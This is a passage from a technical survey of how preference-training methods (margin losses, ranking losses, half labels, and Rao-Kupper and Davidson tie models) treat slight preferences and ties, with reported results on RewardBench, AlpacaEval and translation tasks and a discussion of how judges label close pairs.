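Scaling did best overall. It also did best on the benchmark's comparisons between good and great responses, although a loss that gives slight pairs less relative influence might be expected to do badly there. Wang and colleagues suggest that slight labels contain more errors, so relying on them less makes training more robust. But they chose each model's learning rate and saved version by its RewardBench score, so scaling's lead of about one point is less certain. When they used the same three losses for DPO, the results were almost identical, with win rates of 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0% on one test and standard errors of about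 1.7 points.

Even the slight pairs in this experiment were fairly clear. Wang and colleagues left out the 22% of comparisons whose average strength rounded to zero, because they expected these to add noise. Their annotation rules also reserved "slightly better" for pairs whose responses were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well. Scaling therefore gave more influence to differences in correctness and less to minor differences in clarity and formatting, which may explain some of the gain.

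### Ranking comparisons by strength

A fixed code such as 1, 2 and 3 assumes that the steps are equal and that all annotators use the scale alike. *ResponseRank* uses only the order. It sorts several comparisons from strongest to weakest, usually within a group such as one annotator's labels, and trains the margins to follow that order. For a clear pair and a slight pair, with margins c and s, the loss is:

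loss = −log( e^c / (e^c + e^s + 1) ) − log σ(s)

The 1 represents an imaginary comparison with a margin of 0. It is ranked last because every real margin should be positive. If the group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to the plain loss.

When both margins are 0, the slight pair pushes with a strength of 0.17 instead of 0.50, and the clear pair with 0.67. Unlike the other methods, this one can also push a slight pair's margin down. Setting the push on s to zero gives:

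s = ½ log( 1 + e^c )

If the clear pair has a margin of 4, the slight pair's margin stops at 2.0. But the formula sets no upper limit on c, so both margins can grow together.

The largest language test used MultiPref, which has four annotations for each comparison. The researchers repeated training 30 times and tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, which contains unfamiliar data. Measuring strength by agreement among the four annotators improved the score by 3.0 points over the plain loss. Using the annotators' own reports of "slight" or "clear" improved it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The researchers attribute the smaller gain to noise in such reports and to the use of only two levels of strength, chosen unequally often, which leaves few pairs to rank against each other. Response times did not work well as a measure of strength either.

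Measuring agreement requires several annotations per pair, and agreement misrepresents the true gap when the annotators share a bias. Some of the improvement on MultiPref's own test set was unrelated to preference strength, because even random rankings outperformed the plain loss there when both were trained for three passes. Random rankings did not help on RewardBench 2.

### Margins corrected for uncertainty

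Annotators may disagree because two responses are close or because the prompt is unclear. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, add a scale q for each prompt and test two ways of combining it with a required margin:

loss = −log σ( margin / q − m )

loss = −log σ( (margin − m) / q )

A larger q weakens the push on an uncertain prompt. Under the second formula, a slight pair with a margin of 0 pushes with a strength of 0.31 when q is 2 and 1.76 when q is 0.5. The first formula also raises the margin the model must reach, from m to q × m.

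Estimating q is difficult because most prompts in the data have only one pair of responses. Khorasani and colleagues train five preliminary models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and measure margins on the remaining fifth. They then train a small network to predict q from the prompt, giving larger values where margins tend to fall short of the required ones. They caution that q may reflect the preliminary models' errors as well as uncertainty among annotators.

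Their most successful version uses the second formula and also divides each response's log-probability ratio by its length. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a larger dataset from the same series, and used a reward model to compare the results with plain DPO on 800 prompts.

| Method | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|
| Required margin alone | 54.8% |
| Required margin and q | 55.8% |
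| Required margin and division by length | 56.6% |
| Required margin, q and division by length | 65.3% |
| SimPO, which divides by length and ignores strength | 58.9% |

Strength labels alone made little difference here. A one-billion-parameter model trained with the required margin won only 50.6% of comparisons. The full method had a clear advantage and produced answers 4% shorter than plain DPO's, though each result comes from one training run.

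The table below compares the push on a slight pair with the push on a "much better" pair under each loss. The ranking row applies when the two pairs are in the same group and have the same margin. The last row uses the second formula above.

| Loss | Slight, margin 0 | Much better, margin 0 | Slight, margin 2 | Much better, margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Required margin | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
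| Scaled by strength | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Ranking | 0.17 | 0.67 | −0.35 | 0.53 |
| Required margin, q = 2 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

### Effects on spurious weight

The two-weight example from the comparison of slight preferences with ties can also show how strength labels affect a model's reliance on a spurious feature. Suppose annotators call a gap of 2 "much better", a gap of 0.5 "better" and a gap of 0.2 "slightly better", and that pairs labelled "slightly better" make up 30% of the data. The table gives the spurious weight divided by the causal weight, because requiring a margin enlarges all the weights.

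| Slight pairs in the data | Plain loss | Required margin | Scaled by strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Correct labels, higher spurious score wins 52% | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Correct labels, higher spurious score wins 75% | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Biased judge | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Scaling limits the damage from slight pairs that lean towards the spurious feature, but also weakens the benefit from well-balanced ones. The required margin does better in every row because its target rises with the gap, so the causal feature can account for more of each target by itself. Under each loss, the model still does better without the leaning or biased pairs.

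These benefits depend on strength labels matching the true gap. Suppose annotators always pick the right winner but call it "much better" when it has the higher spurious score and "slightly better" when it has the lower one. On ordinary pairs alone, the ratio then rises from 0.30 under the plain loss to 0.76 with a required margin and 1.00 with scaling, so a developer who does not trust the strength labels is safer ignoring them.

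### Discarding close pairs

The simplest way to handle slight preferences is to discard them. Meta dropped pairs with similar responses when it trained Llama 3 in 2024, and research teams still routinely drop ties. Khorasani and colleagues exclude ties, and so does *ResponseRank*, although it suggests that they could serve as evidence of a small gap.

Several experiments have found that models learn less from a pair with a slight preference than from one with a strong preference. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compared three sets of 5,000 pairs that differed in the score gap between the two responses. On SysBench, a test of following instructions, the model satisfied 83.2% of constraints after training on gaps of at least 3 points, 82.9% with gaps of 2 and 80.9% with gaps of 1. The paper attributes the decline to occasional errors by the AI judge,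 which are more likely to reverse the preference label when the responses are close.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) chose responses by where they fell in the range of reward scores for each prompt. When the preferred responses were two standard deviations above the mean, the model learned much less if the rejected responses were one standard deviation above it than if they were further down. The preferred responses were equally good in both cases, so their quality cannot explain the difference. Still, no choice of pairs made the model worse than before preference training.

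These results help a team decide which 5,000 pairs to label. They do not show that a team should delete slight preferences it already has, because there was no comparison of training on a fixed set of clear pairs with and without slight preferences added.

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested discarding difficult preference pairs. They trained models on half of the data and measured the loss on each pair in the other half, repeating this three times with different splits. They treated pairs with higher loss as more difficult, discarded the hardest 50%, and trained on the rest from easiest to hardest. On AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's, the win rate rose from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B.

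The researchers reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs to check whether those pairs were mislabelled. This did not help, and they concluded that the pairs exceeded the models' capacity. However, the pairs could still be close ones with noisy labels, because random labels remain random when reversed. The evidence on model size is stronger. The best share of data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion, so much larger models may need little filtering of this kind.

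Deleting half the pairs also lowered Mistral-7B's score on a test of school mathematics, from 30.4% with plain DPO to 14.5%. Keeping 60% of the pairs raised it to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of mathematical examples and a change in answer format. They also report that their method tends to favour longer responses.

### A small gap and a high loss

A pair can be difficult in this sense without having a small true gap. Its loss is high if a model trained on similar data ranks the loser above the winner, which can happen because the gap is small, the label is wrong, or the winner lacks a spurious feature that winners usually have. The sunlight pair would be difficult for any model that had learned to favour length.

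In the two-weight example, half of the ordinary pairs have a gap of 2 and half have a gap of 0.5. If the developer discards every pair with a gap of 0.5, the ratio of spurious to causal weight falls from 0.30 to 0, because the causal feature alone can bring all the remaining pairs to the same target. If the developer instead discards only the eighth of the data with the highest loss, the ratio rises to 0.81, because those pairs have a small gap and a winner with the lower spurious score, which made them the best evidence against the spurious feature.

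In the example, cutting deeper, to half the data, would remove all the close pairs and bring the ratio back to 0. Gaps in real data vary more smoothly. If the two kinds of pair have similar gaps, a limit on the loss removes more of the pairs in which the spurious feature opposes quality, so the lean among the remaining pairs grows. Whether this outweighs the benefit of having fewer close pairs depends on the data and the limit.

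Filtering by gap has the same problem when a biased reward model estimates the gaps. A reward model that gives quality a weight of 1 and the spurious feature a weight of 0.5 would assign its smallest estimated gap to the same eighth of the data. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) warns that a reward model's bias towards length can corrupt data selection in this way. Its method balances the lengths of responses in the reward model's training data and adds a length penalty before using the estimated gaps.

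### Arguments for keeping them

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends selecting pairs on which the model's margin is small, because they produce larger updates and carry more information. This does not necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, because a model's margin may be near zero even when the true gap is large, if the model has not yet learned the relevant feature. The paper also treats negative margins as undesirable, so it gives little support to keeping pairs that a biased model ranks the wrong way round.

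In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue for using slight preferences. About half of the pairs in UltraFeedback differ by less than one rating point, so discarding them all would lose much of the data. The researchers first confirmed that models trained with DPO learn less from 5,000 close pairs than from 5,000 clear ones. They suspect that when two responses are very similar, lowering the probability of the rejected one can also lower the probability of the preferred one. However, this risk comes from similar wording, and responses of similar quality, like the two sunlight answers, may share few words.

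MixDPO applies DPO to the clearer pairs, then trains the model to imitate the winners of the 7,387 closest ones. The loss for a close pair is the average of −log(probability) over the words or word fragments of the winner. This loss doesn't include the loser, so it doesn't directly train the model to widen the margin between the two responses.

| Method, with Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
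|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 16.8% | 9.4% | 20.4% |
| Selective DPO (Gao and colleagues' method) | 30.4% | 8.9% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO | 36.7% | 14.4% | 16.6% |

Imitating the close winners also gave a better length-adjusted result than stopping after the DPO stage, which is direct evidence against discarding close pairs. But the method did worse than plain DPO on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, and its results depended heavily on the cutoff for a close pair. When the researchers moved about half of the pairs into the imitation stage, the length-adjusted win rate fell to 3.8%, almost the same as before preference training.

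The experiment shows that a response from a close pair can be worth imitating, but it provides little evidence about the value of knowing that the response was slightly better than another. A run that imitated the same number of winners from clear pairs would help to separate these two effects. Length still seems to account for much of MixDPO's success, although Pang and colleagues say that the imitation stage counteracts overly long responses. MixDPO's raw win rate is 22 points above its length-adjusted one, compared with 7 points for plain DPO.

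Results differ on whether Selective DPO still beats plain DPO after win rates are adjusted for length. In Pang and colleagues' tests, its raw win rate was nearly twice that of plain DPO, but its adjusted win rate was slightly lower than plain DPO's. Gao and colleagues, who used a different judge, found that the adjusted win rate rose from 18.2% with plain DPO to 24.9% with Selective DPO.

On present evidence, discarding slight preferences is reasonable when an unreliable judge chose the winners and the developer wants better average performance from a small model. The case for discarding them is weaker when the labels are accurate and the winners are balanced on spurious features, as the 52% row in the earlier table shows. It is weakest when the filter relies on a model's loss or scores, because the filter may delete the pairs that contradict the model's bias.

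Benchmark accuracy and win rates cannot show which pairs teach the right features, and reducing a model's reliance on a spurious feature can lower its accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Bu and colleagues (2025) in which two methods made reward scores less dependent on length. Both methods lowered overall accuracy at predicting preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. Some of those longer responses may have been more informative, so neither accuracy nor a low correlation with length is enough to judge a training method.

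## Other ways of training on ties: half-and-half labels and models with a tie outcome

Tie training leaves the loss unchanged and represents a tie in the data, either by choosing the winner with a coin flip or by including two copies of the pair with opposite winners. Developers can instead label the pair half-and-half, or use a loss in which a tie is a possible outcome. These methods are more similar to tie training than they seem, and experiments with them provide more evidence on how winner labels and tie labels affect ordinary performance.

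### Half a win for each response

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on people's comparisons of short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. When someone judged two clips equally good, the researchers split the preference equally between them. OpenAI treated ties the same way when training WebGPT (2021), a model that answered questions by searching the web.

Let z be 1 if response A wins, 0 if B wins and 0.5 if they tie, and let m be the model's score for A minus its score for B. The loss is:

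loss = −z log σ(m) − (1 − z) log σ(−m)

With z = 0.5, this loss equals the average loss on the two copies of a two-way tie. Labelling the tie by coin flip also gives the same loss on average, because z is then 0 or 1 with equal probability and the loss is linear in z. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove more generally, in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, that two labelling schemes have the same expected loss if their labels have the same average on every pair.

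The schemes differ in a finite dataset because a half label contains no coin flip for the model to memorize. Liu, Pan and colleagues also prove that finer labels never increase the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of models can fit random noise. A half label balances each tie exactly with one training example instead of two, so there is no need to choose between exact balance and a wider variety of ties. Each tie then counts half as much as a two-way tie.

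The same loss can give a slight preference a finite target margin. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response, then training with z = 0.75. The loss is lowest when σ(m) = 0.75, which happens at a margin of 1.1. For the sunlight pair, z = 0.55 would give the correct margin of 0.2 from a single label. This works only if the labels match people's preferences on average, and the model will also learn to favour long answers if people do.

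### Half labels in reward models

To test finer labels, Liu, Pan and colleagues took a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs and treated the preference probabilities from a 27-billion-parameter reward model as the true ones. They randomly rounded each probability to a coarser label, keeping the average the same. With three levels, for example, a pair with a probability of 0.8 became a tie 40% of the time and a win 60% of the time. They then trained small reward models on each kind of label, five times per kind, and tested them on RewardBench.

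| Labels | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Win or lose | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Win, tie or lose | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a tie option produced most of the possible gain. However, accuracy on unseen pairs from the original dataset varied by less than a percentage point. The experiment's design also favours finer labels, because its simulated annotators were unbiased and their labels tracked the target probabilities.

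A second experiment kept the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties.

| Share of ties | Llama, original dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, original dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

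Ties raised accuracy slightly on the original dataset and had no consistent effect on RewardBench. Accuracy held up even with 75% ties, when only 8,192 ordinary pairs remained. Ties also reduced overconfidence. Gemma's loss, measured against the 27-billion-parameter model's probabilities, was 6.48 without ties and 0.60 with 25% ties. With only ties, the loss settled at 0.69, the value for a model that gives every response the same score.

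### Models that reserve probability for a tie

The Bradley-Terry model has no tie outcome, and statisticians proposed two extensions that add one. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper reasoned in 1967 that judges cannot perceive very small differences, so they declare a tie unless the difference they perceive exceeds a threshold, a. If d is the gap between A and B:

P(A wins) = σ(d − a)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − a)

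P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

Roger Davidson's model of 1970 gives each outcome a weight and divides it by the sum of the three:

A wins : B wins : tie = e^(d/2) : e^(−d/2) : δ

The number δ sets how common ties are. Two equally strong items tie with probability δ/(2 + δ), and when there is no tie, A wins with the usual Bradley-Terry probability (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019, *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*). The Rao-Kupper model does not have this second property.

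Chen and colleagues built both the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models into DPO. They set a = log 3 (about 1.1) for Rao-Kupper and the equivalent of δ = 2 for Davidson, so that equally good responses tie half of the time. At a gap of 1 in A's favour, Rao-Kupper gives A a probability of σ(−0.1) = 0.475 and B a probability of σ(−2.1) = 0.109, which leaves 0.415 for a tie. Davidson's weights are 1.65 for A, 0.61 for B and 2 for a tie, so the probability of a tie is 2/4.26 = 0.47.

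| Model | Gap | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0 | 50% | – | 50% |
| Rao-Kupper | 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Davidson | 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Bradley-Terry | 1 | 73.1% | – | 26.9% |
| Rao-Kupper | 1 | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% |
| Davidson | 1 | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% |

### The force of a tie under each model

The loss on a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded outcome. For a tie under Rao-Kupper, this works out as:

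loss = −log σ(m − a) − log σ(−m − a) + constant

This is a two-way tie with a required margin *a* in each direction. An ordinary pair has the loss −log σ(m − *a*), the same form as the margin loss Meta used for Llama 2.

Davidson's model simplifies further when δ = 2. The probability that A wins becomes σ(m/2)², and the probability of a tie becomes 2σ(m/2)σ(−m/2). The losses are then:

loss for a win = −2 log σ(m/2)

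loss for a tie = −log σ(m/2) − log σ(−m/2) + constant

Both losses are twice the half-label loss at half the margin. A DPO margin is proportional to β, so with the value of δ that Chen and colleagues chose, the Davidson version of DPO at a given β is equivalent to training on half labels with half that β. The equivalence does not hold for other values of δ.

The next table shows how strongly one tie pushes the margin back towards zero, using a = log 3 and δ = 2.

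| Margin | Half label | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.38 |

Rao-Kupper produces the largest gradients on ties, but it also produces larger gradients on ordinary pairs (0.75 instead of 0.50 at a margin of 0), so the relative influence of ties and ordinary pairs changes little.

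### Whether half labels distort preference strength

In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) argue that the Bradley-Terry model underestimates gaps when annotators would have liked to declare a tie. They assume that annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model and flip a coin when forced to break a tie. A reward model then learns the probability of a win plus half the probability of a tie. In the example with a gap of 1, this is 0.475 + 0.208 = 0.683, so the learned gap is 0.77. Small gaps shrink by about a quarter, and no gap shrinks by more than 0.51.

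This compression preserves the order of the responses and leaves ties at zero. It depends on the assumed model. If annotators follow Davidson's model with δ = 2, a win plus half a tie has probability σ(d/2), so every gap shrinks by half and a smaller β can compensate. Firth and colleagues note that fitting Davidson's model uses each item's wins plus half its ties, like a league that awards two points for a win and one for a draw. Liu, Ge and Zhu assume the Rao-Kupper model and do not test it against Davidson's.

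Liu, Pan and colleagues object to tie models because a reward model has to guide later training rather than predict how often people will declare a tie, and because each tie model adds a parameter to tune. The equivalence with Davidson's model supports their objection, since at δ = 2 the extra outcome changes only the scale.

### Winner labels and tie labels on the same pairs

When Chen and colleagues compared winner labels with tie labels on near-ties, they changed the loss as well as the labels. The equivalence lets us separate the two effects by comparing each Davidson run with a plain DPO run at half its β. The doubled loss should matter little, because their optimizer scales its steps to the recent size of the gradients.

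This table does so for Chinese-to-English translation. It gives the BLEURT quality score, with the divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| β in plain DPO | Clear pairs only | Near-ties added, higher-scoring translation wins | Near-ties added, half labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 66.2 (68) | 66.6 (36) | 67.1 (17) |
| 0.3 | 66.4 (63) | 66.6 (26) | 66.9 (27) |
| 0.4 | 66.4 (56) | 66.6 (18) | 67.1 (13) |
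| 0.5 | 66.5 (51) | 66.4 (15) | 67.0 (10) |

Half labels beat winner labels in every row. They also lead by 0.5 to 0.9 points on COMET, a quality measure that was not used to choose the pairs. Near-ties did not raise the best achievable quality, since training on clear pairs alone also reached 67.1 at β = 1.2. But with half labels, the model reached that score while staying much closer to the reference policy.

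Half labels may have done better because winner labels taught the model strong preferences between translations of nearly equal quality. At β = 0.5, the average margin on unseen clear pairs was about 2.3 with winner labels and 2.5 with half labels. On unseen near-ties, the standard deviation of the margins was 3.2 with winner labels and 1.2 with half labels.

Experiments on summarizing online posts gave a similar result. Chen and colleagues treated the pairs that an earlier DPO model separated by the smallest margins as near-ties. At β = 0.05, the trained model beat human-written summaries 70.3% of the time when trained on clear pairs only, 63.3% when the training data also included near-ties labelled with a winner, and 71.5% when those near-ties had half-and-half labels instead. At β = 0.1, the figures were 62.5%, 57.4% and 66.0%. Each figure is based on 256 summaries, so it has a standard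 error of about three percentage points.

The researchers also reversed the winner of every near-tie in the summary data. The win rate went from 58.6% to 60.9%, which is well within the noise, so the original labels seem to have contained little useful information. If the labels were effectively random, they had the same expected loss as half labels, and the damage came from the model fitting their randomness. That is a practical reason to prefer half labels to coin flips. It is weaker evidence about slight preferences where the gap is small but real and the winner has been carefully checked, which neither dataset contained.

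### TODO and ties in chat data

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, also add the Rao-Kupper model to DPO, usually with a threshold of 0.5, at which equally good responses tie 24% of the time. They drew sets of pairs from UltraFeedback and counted two responses as tied if GPT-4 had given them the same quality score. Every set had 20,000 pairs, so ties replaced ordinary pairs. They trained two models for three passes through the data and scored them on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks multi-turn conversations out of 10.

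| Share of ties | Mistral-7B, plain DPO | Mistral-7B, TODO | Llama-3-8B, plain DPO | Llama-3-8B, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

For Mistral, TODO's lead over DPO was largest when the training data had no ties, although Guo and colleagues credit TODO's success to its handling of ties. Without ties, TODO is just DPO with a fixed required margin of 0.5. Adding ties lowered Mistral's scores under both methods. But the best Llama score came from TODO with 20% ties, which is the clearest sign in this table that the ties themselves helped.

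Adding ties did not always hurt plain DPO either. On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, Mistral's average was 66.2% without ties, 70.6% with 10% ties, 70.8% with 20% and 65.6% with 30%. Llama's average stayed within 0.4 points throughout. If the named winners of the tied pairs were arbitrary, these runs resemble training on randomly labelled ties, repeated often enough for the model to memorize some of the labels.

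Guo and colleagues also used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots and can declare a tie. Ties made up 17% of the data. Including them raised TODO's accuracy on unseen clear pairs from 76.8% to 78.5% with a threshold of 0.1, but only from 77.5% to 77.9% with the usual 0.5. Plain DPO's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.3% when ties were included. The test had only 1,500 pairs. At a larger threshold of 0.8, training on UltraFeedback without ties diverged.

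Liu, Ge and Zhu used AI judges to look for ties in more than 160,000 response pairs from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Llama 3 labelled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2 labelled 3,553. The researchers then trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on mixtures of tied and ordinary pairs, using either plain DPO or a Rao-Kupper version of it. The Rao-Kupper version won more often as the share of ties rose, and won clearly when all the training pairs were ties.

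That last result is weaker evidence for learning from ties than it appears, because a DPO model trained only on Rao-Kupper ties should stay at the reference policy, as with two-way ties. The comparison was in effect between an untrained model and one trained by plain DPO to prefer the named winners of near-ties. It suggests that training on near-ties in this way can be worse than not training at all.

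### Recognizing ties and ignoring spurious features

These studies measured task performance, accuracy on preference pairs, closeness to the reference policy and how well a model recognizes ties. None of them reversed a correlation between a spurious feature and quality, so they did not test the main purpose of tie training.

RewardBench 2, released in 2025 after these studies, includes a set of questions called Ties that directly tests whether reward models recognise ties. Each question has several equally correct answers, as when a model is asked to name a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. A model that scores "red" far above "violet" can therefore lose credit. The test shows whether a model treats equally correct answers alike,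 but such short answers leave little room for differences in length, tone or flattery.

The closest evidence about a spurious feature is the length of the translations in Chen and colleagues' French-to-English experiment, which had only about 800 pairs of each kind. These are the results at β = 1.2, where BLEU measures overlap with a human translation:

| Training | Length relative to the human translation | BLEU | BLEURT |
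|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, clear pairs only | 0.98 | 38.8 | 76.5 |
| Plain DPO, near-ties with a named winner | 0.98 | 39.1 | 76.4 |
| Rao-Kupper, near-ties marked as ties | 1.57 | 24.4 | 76.3 |
| Davidson, near-ties marked as ties | 1.20 | 32.1 | 76.6 |

Marking near-ties as ties did not lower BLEURT scores, but the translations became longer, especially with the Rao-Kupper version, and their BLEU scores fell. Chen and colleagues observe that BLEURT can fail to penalize long, repetitive translations. In some of the pairs it scored as equal, the longer translation may therefore have been worse, and labelling those pairs as ties would have weakened the training signal against length. The increase in length was inconsistent, since the Davidson version produced translations of nearly normal length at β = 1.0, and each result comes from one run. The increase did not appear clearly in the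 Chinese-to-English experiment, which had about 20 times as many pairs.

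## Collecting close pairs from human and AI judges

The translation experiments used an automatic metric to find ties, but most developers rely on people or language models to compare responses. How developers word the question to these judges largely determines whether a close pair is labelled a slight preference, labelled a tie or discarded.

### What judges are asked

A forced choice gives the judge no way to report a tie. Wang and colleagues used this format to collect HelpSteer2-Preference, the dataset on which they compared loss functions. Annotators rated one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or marked neither as valid. The researchers left out an "equally good" option to discourage noncommittal answers and make annotators look harder at small differences. Some annotators still wrote in their justifications that the responses were equal.

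Under the guidelines, annotators had to prefer the shorter response when two were otherwise equal. This turns a tie into a slight preference for brevity. Training on these pairs lowers the weight on length and, as with pairs aimed at a known feature, has no natural stopping point. *CARE* (2026) includes an AI-judge prompt that also forbids ties and requires the label "slightly better" for very close pairs. The prompt gives no tie-breaking rule, so the choice depends on the judge's own habits.

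Other formats include a tie option, and Chatbot Arena also lets visitors mark both answers as bad. MultiPref's annotators could declare a tie or call one response slightly or significantly better.

A judge can also score each response separately, so that two responses tie when their scores are equal. Coarse scales produce many false ties. When two responses in HelpSteer2 had the same helpfulness score out of 5, annotators who compared them directly still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), an AI judge used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs tied. Direct comparison reduced ties to 3.9%. Among the 3,662 pairs that had equal scores but differed on a reference measure of quality, direct comparison picked the better response 78.5% of the time.

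| Format | What happens to a close pair | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | It gets a winner, often with the label "slightly better" | Habits or a tie-breaking rule choose the winner |
| Choice with a tie option | It becomes a tie or a slight preference, depending on the judge's threshold | The judge uses "tie" to avoid a hard decision |
| Separate scores | It becomes a tie if both responses get the same score | The scale is too coarse to show a real difference |

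### How common close pairs are

Guo and colleagues counted ties in three public datasets. GPT-4 had given equal scores to 17.0% of the pairs in UltraFeedback and 12.1% of those in a widely used subset. In a collection of Chatbot Arena conversations, 29.4% of the votes were ties. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that ties made up roughly 30 to 40% of three later arena datasets, which covered text, search and images.

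Slight preferences are at least as common as ties. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of pairs had an average label that rounded to zero, and 33.3% had an average label of "slightly better". These slight preferences made up 43% of the pairs with a winner.

These shares depend on the judge as well as the responses. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) used 13,952 comparisons between arguments, in which people declared ties 14 to 18% of the time, depending on the aspect of quality. Mistral-7B, a small model, declared ties up to 92% of the time when prompted to reason step by step, so a developer cannot assume that a judge's tie rate measures how many pairs are truly equal.

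Tie rates also depend on how a tie is defined. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of only 11.4% across pairs of models in Chatbot Arena. Some of the higher arena figures may count "both are bad" votes as ties.

The evidence conflicts on whether ties are more common between evenly matched models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found a median tie rate of 21.1% when neither model clearly won more of the decisive votes. Tang and colleagues found almost no link between ties and the closeness of two models' ratings. They found that ties were 37% more likely on questions GPT-4.1 rated very easy and 35% more likely on those it rated highly objective. They concluded that a tie is weak evidence that two models are equally capable.

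That conclusion is a problem for leaderboards but not for tie training, which needs equally good responses regardless of which models wrote them. A strong model and a weak one can both answer an easy question correctly, and their answers may differ greatly in length and tone. Easy, objective questions could therefore be a good source of ties.

### Agreement on slight preferences

Annotators often disagree about both which response is better and by how much. A common measure of agreement, quadratic-weighted kappa, is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalizes large disagreements most. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for preferences derived from HelpSteer2's separate scores.

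For HelpSteer2-Preference, the raw kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators, was 0.49. It rose to 0.84 when Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and removed pairs where those three were still far apart. Removing pairs with an average label of zero raised it to 0.88. Much of this increase comes from deleting disagreement, so the final figure doesn't show that annotators can reliably judge close pairs.

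Annotators appear to be less reliable when their preferences are slight. The second response shown won 55.6% of the slight preferences and 51.6% of the stronger ones. Wang and colleagues suggest two possible explanations: better models supplied the second response more often, or annotators favour the response they read last. If better models were the cause, the imbalance should be at least as large among the stronger preferences. It is smaller, which points towards a position bias that matters most when responses are close.

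Different groups of annotators can also disagree about which pairs are tied. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts labelled each pair. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs. There were 2,885 pairs on which the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The two groups still gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs, including 9.2% on which they named opposite winners. On the other 14.4%, one group must have declared a tie while the other named a winner.

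These pairs were relatively easy, since both groups were unanimous. Even a tie that two annotators agree on may therefore depend on whom the developer hired.

### What a recorded tie can mean

Balanced labels are appropriate when two responses are equally good. But judges also use the tie label in other situations, where balanced labels can teach the model something wrong. The table illustrates these situations with answers to the sunlight question.

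| What the judge meant | Example | Possible effect of balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | Both answers give 8 minutes and 20 seconds, and one is longer | The model relies less on length |
| Both bad | One answer says 80 minutes and the other says eight days | The model learns that the size of an error does not matter |
| Undecided | The judge does not know the right answer | The model may learn to ignore a real difference in accuracy |
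| Hard to compare | One answer is more accurate and the other is clearer | The model learns an arbitrary exchange rate between accuracy and clarity |
| Annotators split | Half want a brief answer and half want an explanation | The model learns indifference to something that users care about |

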